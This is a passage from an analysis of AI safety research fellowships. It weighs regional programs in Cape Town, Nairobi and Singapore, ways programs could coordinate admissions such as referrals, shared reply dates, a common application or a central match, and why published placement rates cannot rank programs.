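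Only 24 of the review's 92 publications tested how the size of funding related to research performance, and 28 were opinion pieces or similar short articles. Most of the tests found that additional money achieved less, or nothing, above a certain amount of funding. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) reported this pattern in Canada. The threshold varied between fields and countries, so a funder can't use the review to determine when a fellowship has become too large.

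The review also doesn't directly address the choice between one large fellowship and many smaller programs, because Aagaard and colleagues studied grants to individual researchers and groups and deliberately left out work on how to divide money among institutions. Almost half of the publications they reviewed covered medical science, where a large laboratory may need equipment that a fellowship does not.

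MATS spreads the grants it receives among more than a hundred fellows and about as many mentors, so dividing the same money among five programs might support the same people. The review applies more directly to choices within a program, such as whether to give one famous mentor six fellows or six mentors one fellow each. Its evidence gives some support to using six mentors, provided all six can supervise well.

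## Deciding when a regional program is worth running

Some capable people never become fellows because they can't get to the cities where fellowships take place. Organizers often give this as the reason for starting a program somewhere new. It is a good reason if a local cohort would remove the obstacle, but visa support, the option to take part remotely, or a different start date might do so for less money.

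### Who can't get to Berkeley, London or Cambridge

Full-time programs cluster around Berkeley and London. MATS and Astra run in Berkeley. LASR Labs, Pivotal and GovAI have offices in London, as does MATS. ERA is in Cambridge, about an hour from London by train. Most MATS fellows work from Berkeley. Those who choose London usually want to be near their mentor or prefer Britain to the United States.

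Visas are the hardest barrier. MATS provides J-1 exchange-visitor visas for foreign fellows in Berkeley. If a fellow has trouble getting one, MATS can probably offer a desk in London, but it provides no visa support there. This helps a British citizen whose American visa is late much more than an engineer from Kenya or India, who would have to arrange a British visa alone. People on a J-1 also can't participate part-time, so a foreign doctoral student with 20 hours a week to spare would have to join remotely or from Britain.

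Other British programs help with visas. GovAI sponsors three-month temporary work visas, according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, and ERA offers visa support in Cambridge. GovAI pays its London fellows a salary while MATS pays a stipend, so the visa GovAI uses may not suit MATS. Still, a funder who wants MATS to reach more countries should ask what visa support in London would cost before paying for an office in a third city.

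Program dates exclude many students. MATS starts its winter 2027 cohort on January 19, one day after ERA and GovAI, and all three programs run until late March or April. A student with classes that term can't attend any of them, however many places they offer. Parents who can't leave home for three months have a similar problem. MATS considers remote participation for people with family obligations, but decides case by case, mainly based on the mentor's preference.

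Money matters less because the programs pay stipends, though some cover more of a fellow's costs than others. Pivotal Research's accommodation allowance comes to about £220 a week, so a fellow who has to rent a room in London may need to spend part of the stipend on rent.

### Three ways to reach further

An established program can open a branch, keeping its name, application process and senior staff. PIBBSS is doing this with its Cape Town cohort, due to run from November 2026 to February 2027. It pays these fellows $3,000 a month and covers accommodation, workday meals and a return flight. The cohort is open to people from every country, and PIBBSS can provide visa support letters. The dates also fall within the long vacation at southern-hemisphere universities. But PIBBSS mainly wants PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, so the branch does little for new graduates in Cape Town.

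A remote program removes the visa problem and makes family and study commitments much easier to manage. Kairos counted mentees in 55 countries in SPAR's fall 2025 round, which no program with one office could match. Some of them presumably lived in California or London, so the figure doesn't show how many couldn't have attended in person. Remote fellows miss the daily contact with other researchers that MATS considers a core part of its program. Someone who could work full-time but can't get a visa may also find SPAR's 5 to 20 hours a week too little.

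A locally run program can recruit through nearby universities and choose research that depends on knowing the region. But it has to pay its own fixed costs and persuade mentors to trust an unfamiliar organization.

The choice should depend on what keeps people out of the existing fellowships. If applicants can't get American or British visas, a branch or local program in a country that admits them more easily makes sense. If they have jobs or children, a residential program in their own country may not help them any more than one in Berkeley. A local organizer has the biggest advantage when people have never heard of these fellowships or want to study something that few mentors in the hubs know about.

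### Cape Town's first cohort

The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which AI Safety South Africa ran in Cape Town from January to April 2026, shows that a program in a new location can attract many applicants and still be short of money. More than 1,000 people applied. The University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised 12 places, but when the organizers sought donations on Manifund, they had money for only six. They warned that six fellows would be too few to support each other or form a useful network, and wanted 12 to 15.

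The fellowship ended up with ten fellows. At $20,500 each, the two unfilled places would have cost about as much as one more place at MATS. The smaller cohort also spreads any fixed costs over fewer people. If the fellowship used all of AI Safety South Africa's $117,000 grant on top of the $20,500 per fellow, the total would be about $32,200 per fellow, compared with $28,300 for a cohort of 15.

The organizers secured their mentors before they had money for a full cohort. The Cooperative AI Foundation names eight mentors, from institutions including Google DeepMind, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Toronto. None of them works at an African institution. Local research managers, including a PhD student at the University of Cape Town, gave fellows day-to-day help with their projects and careers.

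The ten fellows came from eight countries: South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. At least six of them were from outside Africa, so this was more a global fellowship held in Africa than a fellowship for Africans. That fits one of its stated aims, to give researchers an alternative to countries with restrictive visa rules, but fits less well with another, to create a path into AI safety for African researchers.

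The fellows produced research posters and software, including a tool for testing whether AI agents can represent people's views faithfully in a discussion. Leo Hyams, who runs AI Safety South Africa, called the program a great success. But an organizer's opinion and a set of posters aren't enough to judge whether the fellows did better than they would have remotely. The fellows finished in April, so they have had little time to build careers.

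### ILINA's longer record

ILINA, a research program for young Africans, has run a fellowship since about 2022. In 2024 it offered an introductory seminar in Nairobi or online, followed by three months in which fellows spent at least 20 hours a week on their own projects. In its 2024 call for applications, ILINA promised each fellow $3,500 and direct mentorship. The fellowship covered animal welfare and biological risks as well as AI.

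The ILINA program was still running in 2026, in a different form. *Junior Research Fellowship*, a listing for that year's round, describes a remote program with occasional in-person meetings, a seminar from April to June and project work from August to November. The program offered $5,000 and had separate tracks for governance and technical research. ILINA therefore has local leaders and recruits locally without having to house a cohort.

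The ILINA Program makes better use of its location in its research topics than in its format. *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists seven areas, three of them specific to Africa or the Global South. Fellows could advise African governments on AI policy, study how European AI law affects poorer countries, or interview experts about harms that might arise there. The other four areas, which include whistleblower protection and the law on AI agents, don't require a program in Africa.

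ILINA's alumni have gone on to GovAI's fellowship, the AI Futures Fellowship and a training program for animal advocates. This is evidence that a regional program can prepare people for programs in the hubs, but a funder can't tell from ILINA's call how many alumni did this.

Cecil Abungu, ILINA's organizer, has also sought money to raise stipends from $5,000 to $12,000, in line with other fellowships. His Manifund appeal, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, was $79,950 short of its goal. For 20 hours a week from August to November, the increase would raise pay from about $14 an hour to about $34. Living costs are usually lower in Nairobi than in Berkeley, but a graduate choosing between ILINA and a technology job may still need more than $5,000. The program has had substantial support before, when Open Philanthropy gave Abungu $294,000 to organize a fellowship for students and recent graduates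 across English-speaking Africa.

### Newer and less certain programs

The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) scheduled its first fellowship for September 21 to December 4, 2026. SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship Applications Open* lists mentors from Tsinghua and Fudan universities in China, the National University of Singapore, Oxford and the research nonprofit FAR.AI. It would probably be harder to bring those Chinese and Western researchers together at a fellowship in California. SASH also had a local community to build on. The hub began as a shared office and events space, and it advertised launch talks by members from FAR.AI, Apart Research and Truthful AI.

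Impact Academy tried another approach, recruiting scientists and engineers worldwide and placing them with existing AI safety research organizations. Its *Launching Applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship 2025!* offered placements of three to six months at organizations such as FAR.AI and the UK AISI, "subject to visa." Fellows with visa delays could work from shared offices in AI safety hubs, though some would presumably need a visa for those too. This approach helps talented people get noticed, but it still depends on governments granting them visas.

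Impact Academy also incubated Axiom Futures, which began a two-month, full-time pilot for Indian researchers in June 2024, with mentors from AI safety labs and other institutions. The application link for Impact Academy's global fellowship no longer works, and neither program has a clear public record of later cohorts or alumni. A funder should ask what happened to both programs before copying either.

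| Program | Began | Cohort size | Money | Mentors | Latest known round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, Cape Town | 2026 | 10 | About $20,500 per fellow | Universities and companies outside Africa | January–April 2026 |
| ILINA, Nairobi and remote | About 2022 | Not stated | $5,000 per fellow | Individual mentors, not named | April–November 2026 |
| Singapore AI Safety Fellowship | 2026 | Not stated | S$5,000 a month, plus housing and travel | Chinese, Singaporean and Western institutions | September–December 2026 |
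| Axiom Futures, India | 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | AI safety labs and institutions | Summer 2024 |

*LATAM Research Fellowship* proposed a 12-week mentorship program in Latin America, based on the hypothesis that the region has a lot of untapped talent. The hypothesis is plausible, but such a program would still have to test it, so it isn't evidence that the program would work.

### Why policy fellowships are tied to places

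A technical researcher can run the same experiment in Nairobi or Berkeley, but someone who wants to influence American or European policy usually has to live where officials work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that governance jobs often require people to be in Washington or Brussels, and that some public posts also require citizenship, a security clearance, or a law or policy degree. Organizers of a policy fellowship should therefore choose its location, and sometimes its fellows, to suit the jobs they hope fellows will get.

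GovAI has done this by running fellowships in two countries. It hired a coordinator for Washington in April 2025 and opened its first cohort there that October, while continuing to run two cohorts a year in Britain. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 81 fellows for the year, though the director's introduction gives 74. The new branch needed local staff, but it shared a talent director and a reputation with the British program. Washington still seems to be the smaller site. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) shows 16 fellows, and its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) shows 36.

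GovAI sponsors visas in London, but its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* accepts only people who already have the right to work in the United States. That limits access, but it also reduces the risk of training people for jobs they can't take. A permanent resident can still join the fellowship and be ineligible for many federal jobs. GovAI also makes some allowance for people already in Washington. For its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*, it was willing to consider exceptions to the full-time rule for think tank researchers and government staff.

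Talos Network is a separate organization focused on Europe. About 50 people a year take its eight-week online course and then attend a one-week summit in Brussels. The best get six-month paid placements at think tanks, governments and international bodies. Talos thus lets people study at home and brings them to Brussels when being there matters most. Talos Network's *Support Talos AI Policy Placements* puts the cost at €1,000 per summit participant and €20,000 per placement. *Talos Fellowship*, a listing for its spring 2026 cohort, states a strong preference for EU citizens because of the eligibility rules for key jobs in EU institutions.

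Talos reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70%, moved into roles that contribute directly to AI policy and safety. GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. These figures don't show that Talos is better, because GovAI leaves out temporary jobs and AI safety work outside governance, while Talos sets no time limit and counts a wider range of roles. One reader of the Talos appeal asked whether its fellows reduce the risks from AI more than the people who would otherwise have been hired, which neither percentage measures.

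The clearest argument for a separate European program may be its funding. Most of Talos's money has come from Coefficient Giving, and Talos believes that some European governments and think tanks hesitate to accept staff funded by a single American donor. Talos described the evidence for this as early and not decisive for every role, and sought €200,000 from other donors for government placements. A Brussels branch of GovAI would have the same problem if it relied on the same donor. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which is also American, announced a $129,000 grant to Talos (*Talos Network*, 2026).

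### Supervision, employers and people who leave

Skeptics of regional programs worry first about supervision. A city with few AI safety researchers can't provide many mentors, and a fellow whose mentor is on another continent could have worked from home. Organizers reply that local research managers and other fellows provide daily support while distant mentors give expert advice. Organizers in Cape Town have recruited well-known mentors this way, but that doesn't show that fellows learn as much from remote mentors as they would from mentors in the same building.

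Distance also makes scheduling harder. One of the Cape Town mentors works at the University of Washington in Seattle, where 9 a.m. in January is 7 p.m. in Cape Town. A mentor in Germany is only an hour behind. An African program can therefore work more easily with European mentors than with Californian ones, even though California has more of the field's employers.

A second worry is that regional fellows have less contact with those employers. A fellow in Nairobi has to arrange a call with a future manager whom a fellow in Berkeley may meet at lunch. Some regional organizers hope to create jobs nearby. AI Safety South Africa wanted its fellowship to supply researchers to South African universities, and *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*, from the Canadian development research agency IDRC, announced an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at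 the University of Cape Town. A new research center helps, but there is no evidence yet that it will hire fellows regularly.

If the best alumni move to London or Berkeley, as skeptics also predict, a regional program can still succeed in bringing more good researchers into the field. Even before it ran its own fellowship, AI Safety South Africa counted a future MATS fellow among the people it had helped. But these moves are a loss if the goal is to build a research community in Africa, at least until some of those people return. A program that promises both should state in advance which alumni it will count as successes.

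Fellows who move abroad afterward also face the visa problem again. A fellow with a finished paper and a well-known referee may persuade an employer to sponsor them for a permanent job, and an employer has more reason to sponsor someone than a three-month program does. But if every good next step is in a country that won't admit the fellow, the regional program has only delayed the problem.

### A test before launching

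An organizer can check most of this before renting an office.

1. **Local applicants whom others don't reach.** Ask finalists whether they could accept a full-time place in Berkeley, London or Cambridge, and if not, what stops them. Suppose a program admits 12 people at $20,500 each and eight of them could have gone to London. It has spent $246,000 to reach four people whom the hubs couldn't take, or $61,500 for each. If visa support or a remote place would have been enough for those four, either would probably have been a better use of the money.

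2. **Mentors secured before launch.** Every planned place should have a named mentor who has agreed to the dates, the weekly hours and a meeting time that works in both time zones. The organizer should also find out whether those mentors would otherwise have supervised fellows elsewhere. If there are mentors for only six people, a cohort of 12 is too big, however many people apply.

3. **A next step for alumni.** The organizer should be able to name specific jobs, placements, doctoral positions or further fellowships that the cohort could apply for, and check that their citizenship and visa rules don't exclude most of the fellows. A promise to introduce people to employers is much weaker than a placement that an employer has already agreed to offer.

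If local demand is uncertain, a short course is a cheap way to measure it. Manifund's *AI Safety Nepal* budgets $5,527 for a five-week discussion program and $5,500 to mentor three to five of the resulting projects for another three months. The total is just over half the cost of one fellow in Cape Town. A strong first round can overstate continuing demand, though, because it may draw on everyone in the region who has been waiting for such a program. The second round will show how many new people appear each year.

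## Coordinating separate programs

Every new program gives applicants another form and another deadline. It also turns away people whom a similar program would have accepted. Organizers can reduce both problems without merging their programs. Some methods need only an email between two directors, while others require every program to give up some control over its admissions.

### Calendars and rejection letters

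A calendar is the easiest thing for separate programs to share. In 2026, Pivotal and *Astra Fellowship* both set an application deadline of May 3. Later rounds can clash too. A MATS fellow who had applied to seven programs argued in *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* that a week is enough time for one program's second round but not for several. Clashes are hardest on people with full-time jobs, and the best candidates will probably skip the less prestigious program. The fellow suggested giving applicants two weekends for each round and publishing mentor lists early, since spending 20 minutes on each of ten mentors takes more than three hours.

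A small program has the most to gain from staggered deadlines, and it can move its own away from MATS's without waiting for other programs. A shared calendar would help only if organizers filled it in before announcing their dates. Even then, it could fail because university terms and mentors' schedules leave some programs little choice of dates.

Żurek suggests in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that rejection letters list similar programs that are open or will open soon. This is easy to do, since the sender doesn't need anyone's permission, and it saves applicants some searching. In its 2025 call for applications, Pivotal recommended ERA to people who wanted a program to find them a mentor, so they could learn of the alternative before being rejected.

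Sending every rejected applicant a list of other programs could create a lot of work for small programs. MATS neither admitted nor waitlisted about 2,000 of its summer 2026 applicants. If a fifth of them used the list to apply to ERA, it would receive 400 more applications, which would take about 67 hours to read at ten minutes each. Most would come from people MATS had screened out early. It would be better to recommend ERA only to applicants whose interests suit it.

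The 2026 post *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* offers two letters that any program can copy. Its author runs a fellowship at the Lisbon AI Safety Hub and wrote them with an AI model's help after comparing letters from 26 organizations. The first letter, for people who fell just below the admission line, tells them they were among the strongest applicants, explains what the program looks for and invites them to a hackathon. The second, for people who need much more preparation, suggests ways to start learning.

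The near-miss letter is the better of the two. The long-shot letter includes a line about having many more strong applicants than places and a request not to read too much into the result. This is kind, but it could encourage someone to reapply next season without changing anything. The author's own fellowship is the only known user of the templates. Other programs could adopt the templates in an afternoon, though deciding who gets which letter takes longer.

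### Referring near misses

A program can also recommend an applicant it narrowly rejected to another program. Żurek suggests letting these applicants skip the first round. That would have saved yeedrag two of the 3.5 hours spent applying to ERA.

The MATS fellow's post includes a draft letter of recommendation for programs to give applicants they reject. The program would name the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, explain why it couldn't offer a place and attach the application. In the fellow's view, anyone unwilling to write such a letter shouldn't tell the applicant that their profile was impressive. The fellow thought only the biggest programs, such as MATS, Astra and Anthropic's, could make these letters normal practice.

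The applicant and both programs have to agree to a referral. The receiving program must also trust the sender's judgment and still have places when the referral arrives. If MATS sends its rejections after Pivotal has filled its cohort, Pivotal can't admit even a strongly recommended applicant until its next round.

Referrals could also lead smaller programs to choose mostly from people MATS had already identified, when much of their value comes from finding people MATS missed. MATS put 63 people on its summer 2026 waitlist, while Pivotal and ERA had about 50 fellows between them that season. If both programs gave priority to people MATS referred, they could fill most of their places from its waitlist.

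Programs are currently slow to share applicants' names with each other. Singh (2026), in *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please*, described recruiting for Frame, a program for people who communicate about AI safety. Singh had to find a contact at another organization, request its spreadsheet of consenting applicants, search it by hand and export the promising names. Those people then had to fill in Frame's form, which repeated basic questions they had already answered. Over a weekend, Singh built a prototype tool for sharing applicant pools and invited others to take the code. One commenter recommended an existing directory run by High Impact Professionals, and another pointed out that Kairos was already testing something very similar.

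### Talent Commons

The system Kairos was testing, Talent Commons, is a shared database of people who have taken part in AI safety programs or applied for jobs in the field. Organizations will be able to search it when hiring or choosing participants. Kairos calls it "consent-first" and promises that candidates can see everything on their profiles, add to it and opt out at any time.

A profile holds career information. According to *Contract Software Engineer*, a June 2026 job advertisement from Kairos, partner organizations would supply data from Airtable (an online spreadsheet and database service) and other systems. The engineer would build a dashboard for candidates, a search page for organizations and a way to record consent. Partners would sign agreements on which of their staff could use the database, and the system would control and log access to the data.

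Kairos hasn't said whether profiles will include test scores, mentors' ratings or past rejections. It also isn't clear whether rejected fellowship applicants will have profiles, since Kairos's description mentions only program participants and job applicants. Rejected applicants would benefit most from referrals, so a program should ask about both points before joining.

Kairos doesn't name the several field-building organizations in the United States that are involved in the pilot. The engineer's advertisement gives MATS, Horizon, Constellation, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours as examples of possible users of the database. Kairos' *Head of Talent Operations*, another June advertisement, also mentions GovAI. Neither advertisement shows that any of these organizations has joined.

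Talent Commons was still a pilot in autumn 2026, though Kairos expected to expand it soon to many more organizations. The engineer was due to start by the end of July on a three-to-five-month contract, so the first full version could have been finished between late October and the end of December. Kairos was also still looking for someone to bring in partners and maintain the data, a position listed on the *Opportunities Board*, a job site for people interested in effective altruism, with a September 25 deadline. The June advertisement made Kairos's own recruitment the new employee's first priority, which may slow work on the database.

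Kairos hopes to eventually use Talent Commons to unify applications to research programs and track what happens to their participants. Neither function exists yet, so a funder planning for 2027 shouldn't count on a common application.

The closest comparison is the candidate database at 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. Its job advertisement on Escape the City describes 187 searches for 79 organizations in one quarter. 80,000 Hours had suggested about one in six of the people eventually hired. That is a good result for a single source of candidates, but about half of the people hired had never been in the database. Staff also sometimes overlooked the right person in the database because they knew too little about them. Talent Commons will have the same problems unless programs keep adding people and updating their profiles.

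Talent Commons also needs programs to trust Kairos, which runs SPAR and recruits for itself, with the names of their best people. A program that searches the database without contributing names still benefits. If most programs start recruiting through Talent Commons, candidates who opt out will be harder to find, so they will be less free to refuse consent.

Mistakes with the data could also hurt people. yeedrag reports that one part-time program, MARS, sent a second-round rejection email that showed recipients who else had been rejected. A similar mistake with a shared database could affect the whole field. Programs could limit the damage by keeping rejections out of the database.

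### Common mentor evaluations

A fellow usually leaves with one mentor's opinion, which an employer may not know how to interpret. Employers interviewed by MATS suggested that mentors fill in a standard evaluation covering research taste, execution speed, communication and independence. These employers learned little from ordinary academic references, since professors tend to call all their students brilliant.

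A standard form could save employers some interviews and trial tasks. Mentors would have to agree to complete it, and fellows to share it. Programs would also need to agree on what the ratings mean, because an eight from one mentor may be a six from another.

Mentor ratings at MATS suggest that a form with several categories may not tell employers much more than a single grade would. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that one underlying factor explained 60 to 69% of the variation in mentors' four ratings of each fellow, depending on the cohort. If the four ratings were unrelated, the figure would be about 25%. Fellows who are strong in one category may also be strong in the others, or mentors may form a general impression and give similar marks in every category.

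The ratings aren't completely interchangeable, since a second factor explained another 21 to 23%. But asking mentors for evidence would probably be more useful than asking them for more scores. A mentor could describe a decision the fellow made without help, a problem the fellow failed to notice, and how the fellow compares with others the mentor has supervised.

Mentors may be less frank if fellows can read their evaluations. Talent Commons promises candidates access to everything on their profiles, so evaluations stored there could soon become as flattering as professors' references. Removing that right would be worse, because fellows couldn't correct an unfair evaluation that several employers might read. Examples also help fellows correct unfair evaluations, because a specific event is easier to dispute than a low score.

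### Agreed reply dates

Suppose ERA offers an engineer a place and wants an answer within a week, but MATS won't decide for another three weeks. She can accept and give up her chance at MATS, or decline and risk having nothing. She might also accept and then withdraw, leaving ERA to find a replacement late. Programs could prevent this by agreeing not to require an answer to any offer before a shared date. American graduate schools have a similar arrangement, which generally gives students until April 15 to decide on offers of funding.

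This works only if competing programs make their offers before the agreed date. It is also harder on small programs than on large ones. If ten people hold on to offers from ERA while they wait to hear from MATS, ERA can't give those places to anyone else, and the people on its waitlist may make other plans. ERA might reasonably ask MATS to decide earlier in return.

American medicine shows how such agreements can fail. In the 1940s, hospitals competed for medical students by making offers earlier and earlier, sometimes two years before graduation. Medical schools stopped this by withholding students' records until an agreed date. Hospitals then began demanding answers within hours, because if their first choice took a week to decline, their second choice might already have accepted another offer. The hospitals eventually adopted a central match instead.

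### A common application

With a common application, an applicant fills in one form and chooses which programs receive it. MATS's Anthropic stream already works this way on a small scale. MATS lists 11 Anthropic mentors who share one application, and all of them consider every applicant to the stream. Fellows join a particular mentor's project only in the second week. Sharing an application was relatively easy to arrange because the mentors have the same employer and often supervise projects together.

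A shared application form for separate programs would save applicants less time than one might expect. yeedrag spent 13 hours on the first forms for six programs, excluding SPAR, whose form mixed general and project questions. A single four-hour form replacing all six would have saved nine of the roughly 61 hours yeedrag spent on applications that year. Most of the rest went on questions from individual mentors, tests and interviews. yeedrag had also saved some time already by reusing answers written for MATS.

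The best evidence on what else would change comes from the Common Application, which lets students apply to many American colleges with one form. The economists Brian Knight and Nathan Schiff found in *Reducing Frictions in College Admissions* (2022) that colleges received more applications after joining, but a smaller share of their admitted students enrolled. Students had more offers, and colleges responded by admitting more people.

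A small fellowship would find it harder than a college to fill its places accurately. A program with 30 places needs to make about 38 offers if 80% of people accept, and 50 if a common application lowers the share who accept to 60%. Even if the program predicts the new rate perfectly, chance will often leave it three or four fellows over or short, which is more than 10% of the cohort. A college with 2,000 places and the same rate would typically miss by about 28 students, or 1.4%. The fellowship can avoid taking too many people by making offers in stages from a waitlist, but then some applicants will wait weeks for an answer.

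More applications also mean more reading for programs, and the extra applications may go mostly to programs that already have plenty. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that SPAR's most popular project in fall 2025 drew 249 applications. Programs could limit this by capping how many programs each person can apply to, though too low a cap would hurt people whom the first few programs misjudge. Every program would also have to agree on the questions. If each one adds its own, applicants will have to fill out the common form as well as most of the old ones.

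### How a central match works

Under a common application, each program still makes its own offers, while a central match replaces those offers with a single calculation that assigns the places. American medicine has used a match, now called the National Resident Matching Program, to place new doctors in hospital training since the early 1950s. After interviews, each doctor ranks the programs they would accept, and each program ranks the doctors it would take. A computer then matches doctors to programs, and the result binds both sides.

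Suppose MATS, ERA and Pivotal each had one place and three applicants.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | MATS | ERA | Pivotal |
| Ben | MATS | Pivotal | ERA |
| Chen | ERA | MATS | Pivotal |
| MATS | Chen | Ben | Amira |
| ERA | Amira | Chen | Ben |
| Pivotal | Ben | Amira | Chen |

The computer takes the applicants one at a time, and every placement is provisional until the end.

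1. Amira tries MATS, which has a free place and holds it for her.
2. Ben tries MATS, which ranks him above Amira. He takes her place, and she moves down her list to ERA, which is free.
3. Chen tries ERA, but it ranks Amira higher and keeps her. Chen tries MATS next and replaces Ben, who moves down his list to Pivotal.

Everyone now has a place, so the match ends with Chen at MATS, Amira at ERA and Ben at Pivotal. Ben would rather be at MATS, but MATS ranked Chen above him. No applicant and program would both rather have each other than the match they got, so nobody has a reason to make a private deal afterwards. Applicants can also safely list their true first choice. Ben lost nothing by trying MATS first, because Pivotal considered him just as seriously when he reached it.

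A match would save programs from chasing replies and replacing people who withdraw. But it works only if almost every major program takes part. If Anthropic stayed out and made offers a month earlier, the applicants it chose would have to accept or decline before knowing whether they would match elsewhere. American gastroenterologists abandoned their fellowship match in the late 1990s, after many programs had begun hiring outside it, and brought it back only in 2006.

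A match is also harder to run for fellowships than for hospital training, partly because fellows often have to suit a particular mentor. MATS found that interpretability streams put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skills, while streams on controlling and overseeing AI systems favored software engineering and soft skills. Each stream could submit its own ranking, but that wouldn't help LASR Labs, which needs teams whose members work well together. If a mentor wants two particular fellows or neither, every possible assignment may leave some participants with a reason to make a private deal.

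Fellowships are also harder to match because they start at different times, whereas new American doctors mostly start training around the beginning of July. In 2026, Pivotal's summer program ran from June 29 to August 28, while Constellation's Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream was due to run from September to February. Someone could attend both, so a match that allowed only one placement would remove a useful option. The best group for a trial would be MATS, ERA and GovAI, whose winter 2027 programs all start within a day of each other.

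Even those three have only about 200 places between them, if their cohorts resemble recent ones, while the medical match fills tens of thousands. With so few places, a common reply date and a few phone calls would probably achieve most of what a match could, so they are worth trying first.

### What to share and what to keep separate

A match is the most binding of these arrangements, but it still lets each program judge applicants for itself. MATS can rank an applicant first while ERA ranks the same applicant last. A shared score requires much less of the programs but does more harm to their independence.

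Sharing judgments about applicants saves work only when programs stop making their own. If ERA uses MATS's score instead of reading an application, it saves ten minutes but repeats any mistake MATS made, and the applicant loses the second chance that makes separate selection worth the extra work.

That would matter less if the shared scores were very accurate. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compared MATS's main score for applicants with their results on a five-hour research engineering test designed outside MATS. Among the 87 people who finished the test, the correlation was 0.05. All 87 had already passed MATS's screening, which weakens any correlation. But a second program would mostly use a shared score to choose among people like these, and the score predicted almost nothing about their test results.

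Shared references can repeat mistakes too. In the MATS data, references from people at AI safety organizations were the type most strongly linked to selection. Constellation also encourages Astra applicants to include a referee from its own network. A talented physicist who knows nobody in the field is at a disadvantage in both programs, and sharing the same references wouldn't help. The largest programs' selections are already linked in other ways. Astra takes scores as well as references from MATS, and Constellation handles applications and interviews for Anthropic's fellowship as well as its own, according to an Anthropic job listing.

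Programs should therefore freely share facts about applicants, such as their education, past projects, available dates and right to work in a country, but should rarely share their judgments. With the applicant's consent, a program can also send a referral that recommends reading the application but leaves out its own scores. The receiving program should still make its own decision, and should reserve most of its interviews for people who applied directly, so that it doesn't become an overflow program for MATS.

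Critics could reasonably object that this throws away the most useful evidence. A mentor who has watched someone work for three months knows far more about them than a reviewer who has only read their résumé. Averaging several independent reviews also identifies strong applicants better than having each program rely on its own. And a referral already conveys a judgment, because it implies that another program nearly accepted the applicant.

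The first objection is convincing for people who have already completed a fellowship. Their mentor's detailed account should go to any program or employer they choose, because repeating three months of observation would be wasteful. The objection is much weaker for new applicants, because the shared judgment may be based on ten minutes of reading or a language model's grade.

The second objection depends on programs continuing to review applications themselves. They could each record their own scores before seeing anyone else's, then discuss the applicants they disagree about. This would take more work than selecting separately, so the purpose would be to choose better fellows. As a first trial, MATS and ERA could independently score the same 50 consenting applicants. If they disagreed about many of them, both would learn which applications to read again.

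## Measuring whether a program works

A program can recruit new mentors, choose its fellows well and keep its costs down without changing anyone's career. To learn whether it changes careers, a funder has to compare the program's fellows with similar people who didn't get a place.

### What 17 programs publish

In 2026, Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined what 17 talent programs publish about their results. She used AI to find the figures, then checked each one against the program's own page.

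| What she looked for | Programs that publish it |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, including rejected applicants | 0 of 17 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 of 17 |
| Full cost per outcome | 1 of 17 |
| Response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 of 17 |
| Caveats next to the headline figure | 2 of 17 |

Programs that discuss their counterfactual impact all rely on asking participants what would have happened otherwise.

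The 17 programs come from only 14 organizations, because four are from Kairos. Some are courses or workshops rather than fellowships. The audit also covers only public evidence. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving has studied MATS's impact in detail several times without sharing the results. Those studies may be good, but other donors can't check them and other programs can't learn from them.

AI Safety Camp was the only program that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Thomas-Walters noticed that the richest organizations tended to share the least detail. Kidd said the camp needed the assessment because it struggled to raise money, while better-funded programs had less reason to commission one. If so, funders could get more evidence by asking for it before they pay.

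Small programs can use comparison groups too. Future Academy, a fellowship that had about two full-time staff and wasn't part of the audit, assessed a control group. It also published its full cost, which was $229,726 including salaries, or about $11,000 per fellow. Its organizers still considered the results very uncertain and worried that their conclusions could change within six months.

### Why placement rates can't rank programs

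MATS advertised its summer 2026 cohort with the claim that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security. LASR Labs has claimed 90% in its recruitment posts. The two percentages measure different things, so a funder can't conclude from them that LASR Labs is better at getting people into the field.

| Claim | People counted | What counts as success | Survey response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
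| MATS, about 80% | Alumni who finished before 2025 | Working directly in AI safety or security now | Not given |
| LASR Labs, 90% | Alumni | Having "gone on to work" in AI safety or security | Not given |
| MATS's 2024 survey, 78% | 72 alumni of its first four cohorts | A job, an internship or independent research in AI alignment | 46% |
| Kairos, about 80 people | Past participants in all its programs | A full-time role at an organization that meets Kairos's standard | None, since Kairos searched for people itself |

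An alumnus who spent a year in AI safety and then left could count as a success for LASR Labs but not for MATS. The 80% in MATS's advertisement covers only alumni who graduated before 2025, according to another MATS announcement for the same cohort. The advertisement also mentions 446 fellows, so readers could easily assume that the figure covers all of them. The more recent 75%, for alumni who finished before 2026, includes people who have had less time to find work, so the drop doesn't mean that MATS has become worse.

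Differences in who gets in can reverse the ranking of two programs. Suppose half of one program's 100 fellows already work in AI safety, and 40 of the other 50 find safety jobs. That program reports that 90% of its fellows work in safety. A second program admits 100 people from outside the field, and 80 of them find safety jobs. It reports 80%, although it brought twice as many people into the field.

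In MATS's 2024 survey, 49% of respondents were employed or interning in alignment and 29% were doing independent research. The share working in alignment is therefore 78% or 49%, depending on whether independent research counts. Missing answers could also change the result, since both percentages cover only respondents.

A 46% response rate means about 157 people could have answered and 85 didn't. The true share working in alignment was therefore between 36%, if none of those 85 did, and 90%, if all of them did. It was probably far from both extremes, but LASR Labs's higher figure falls within this range.

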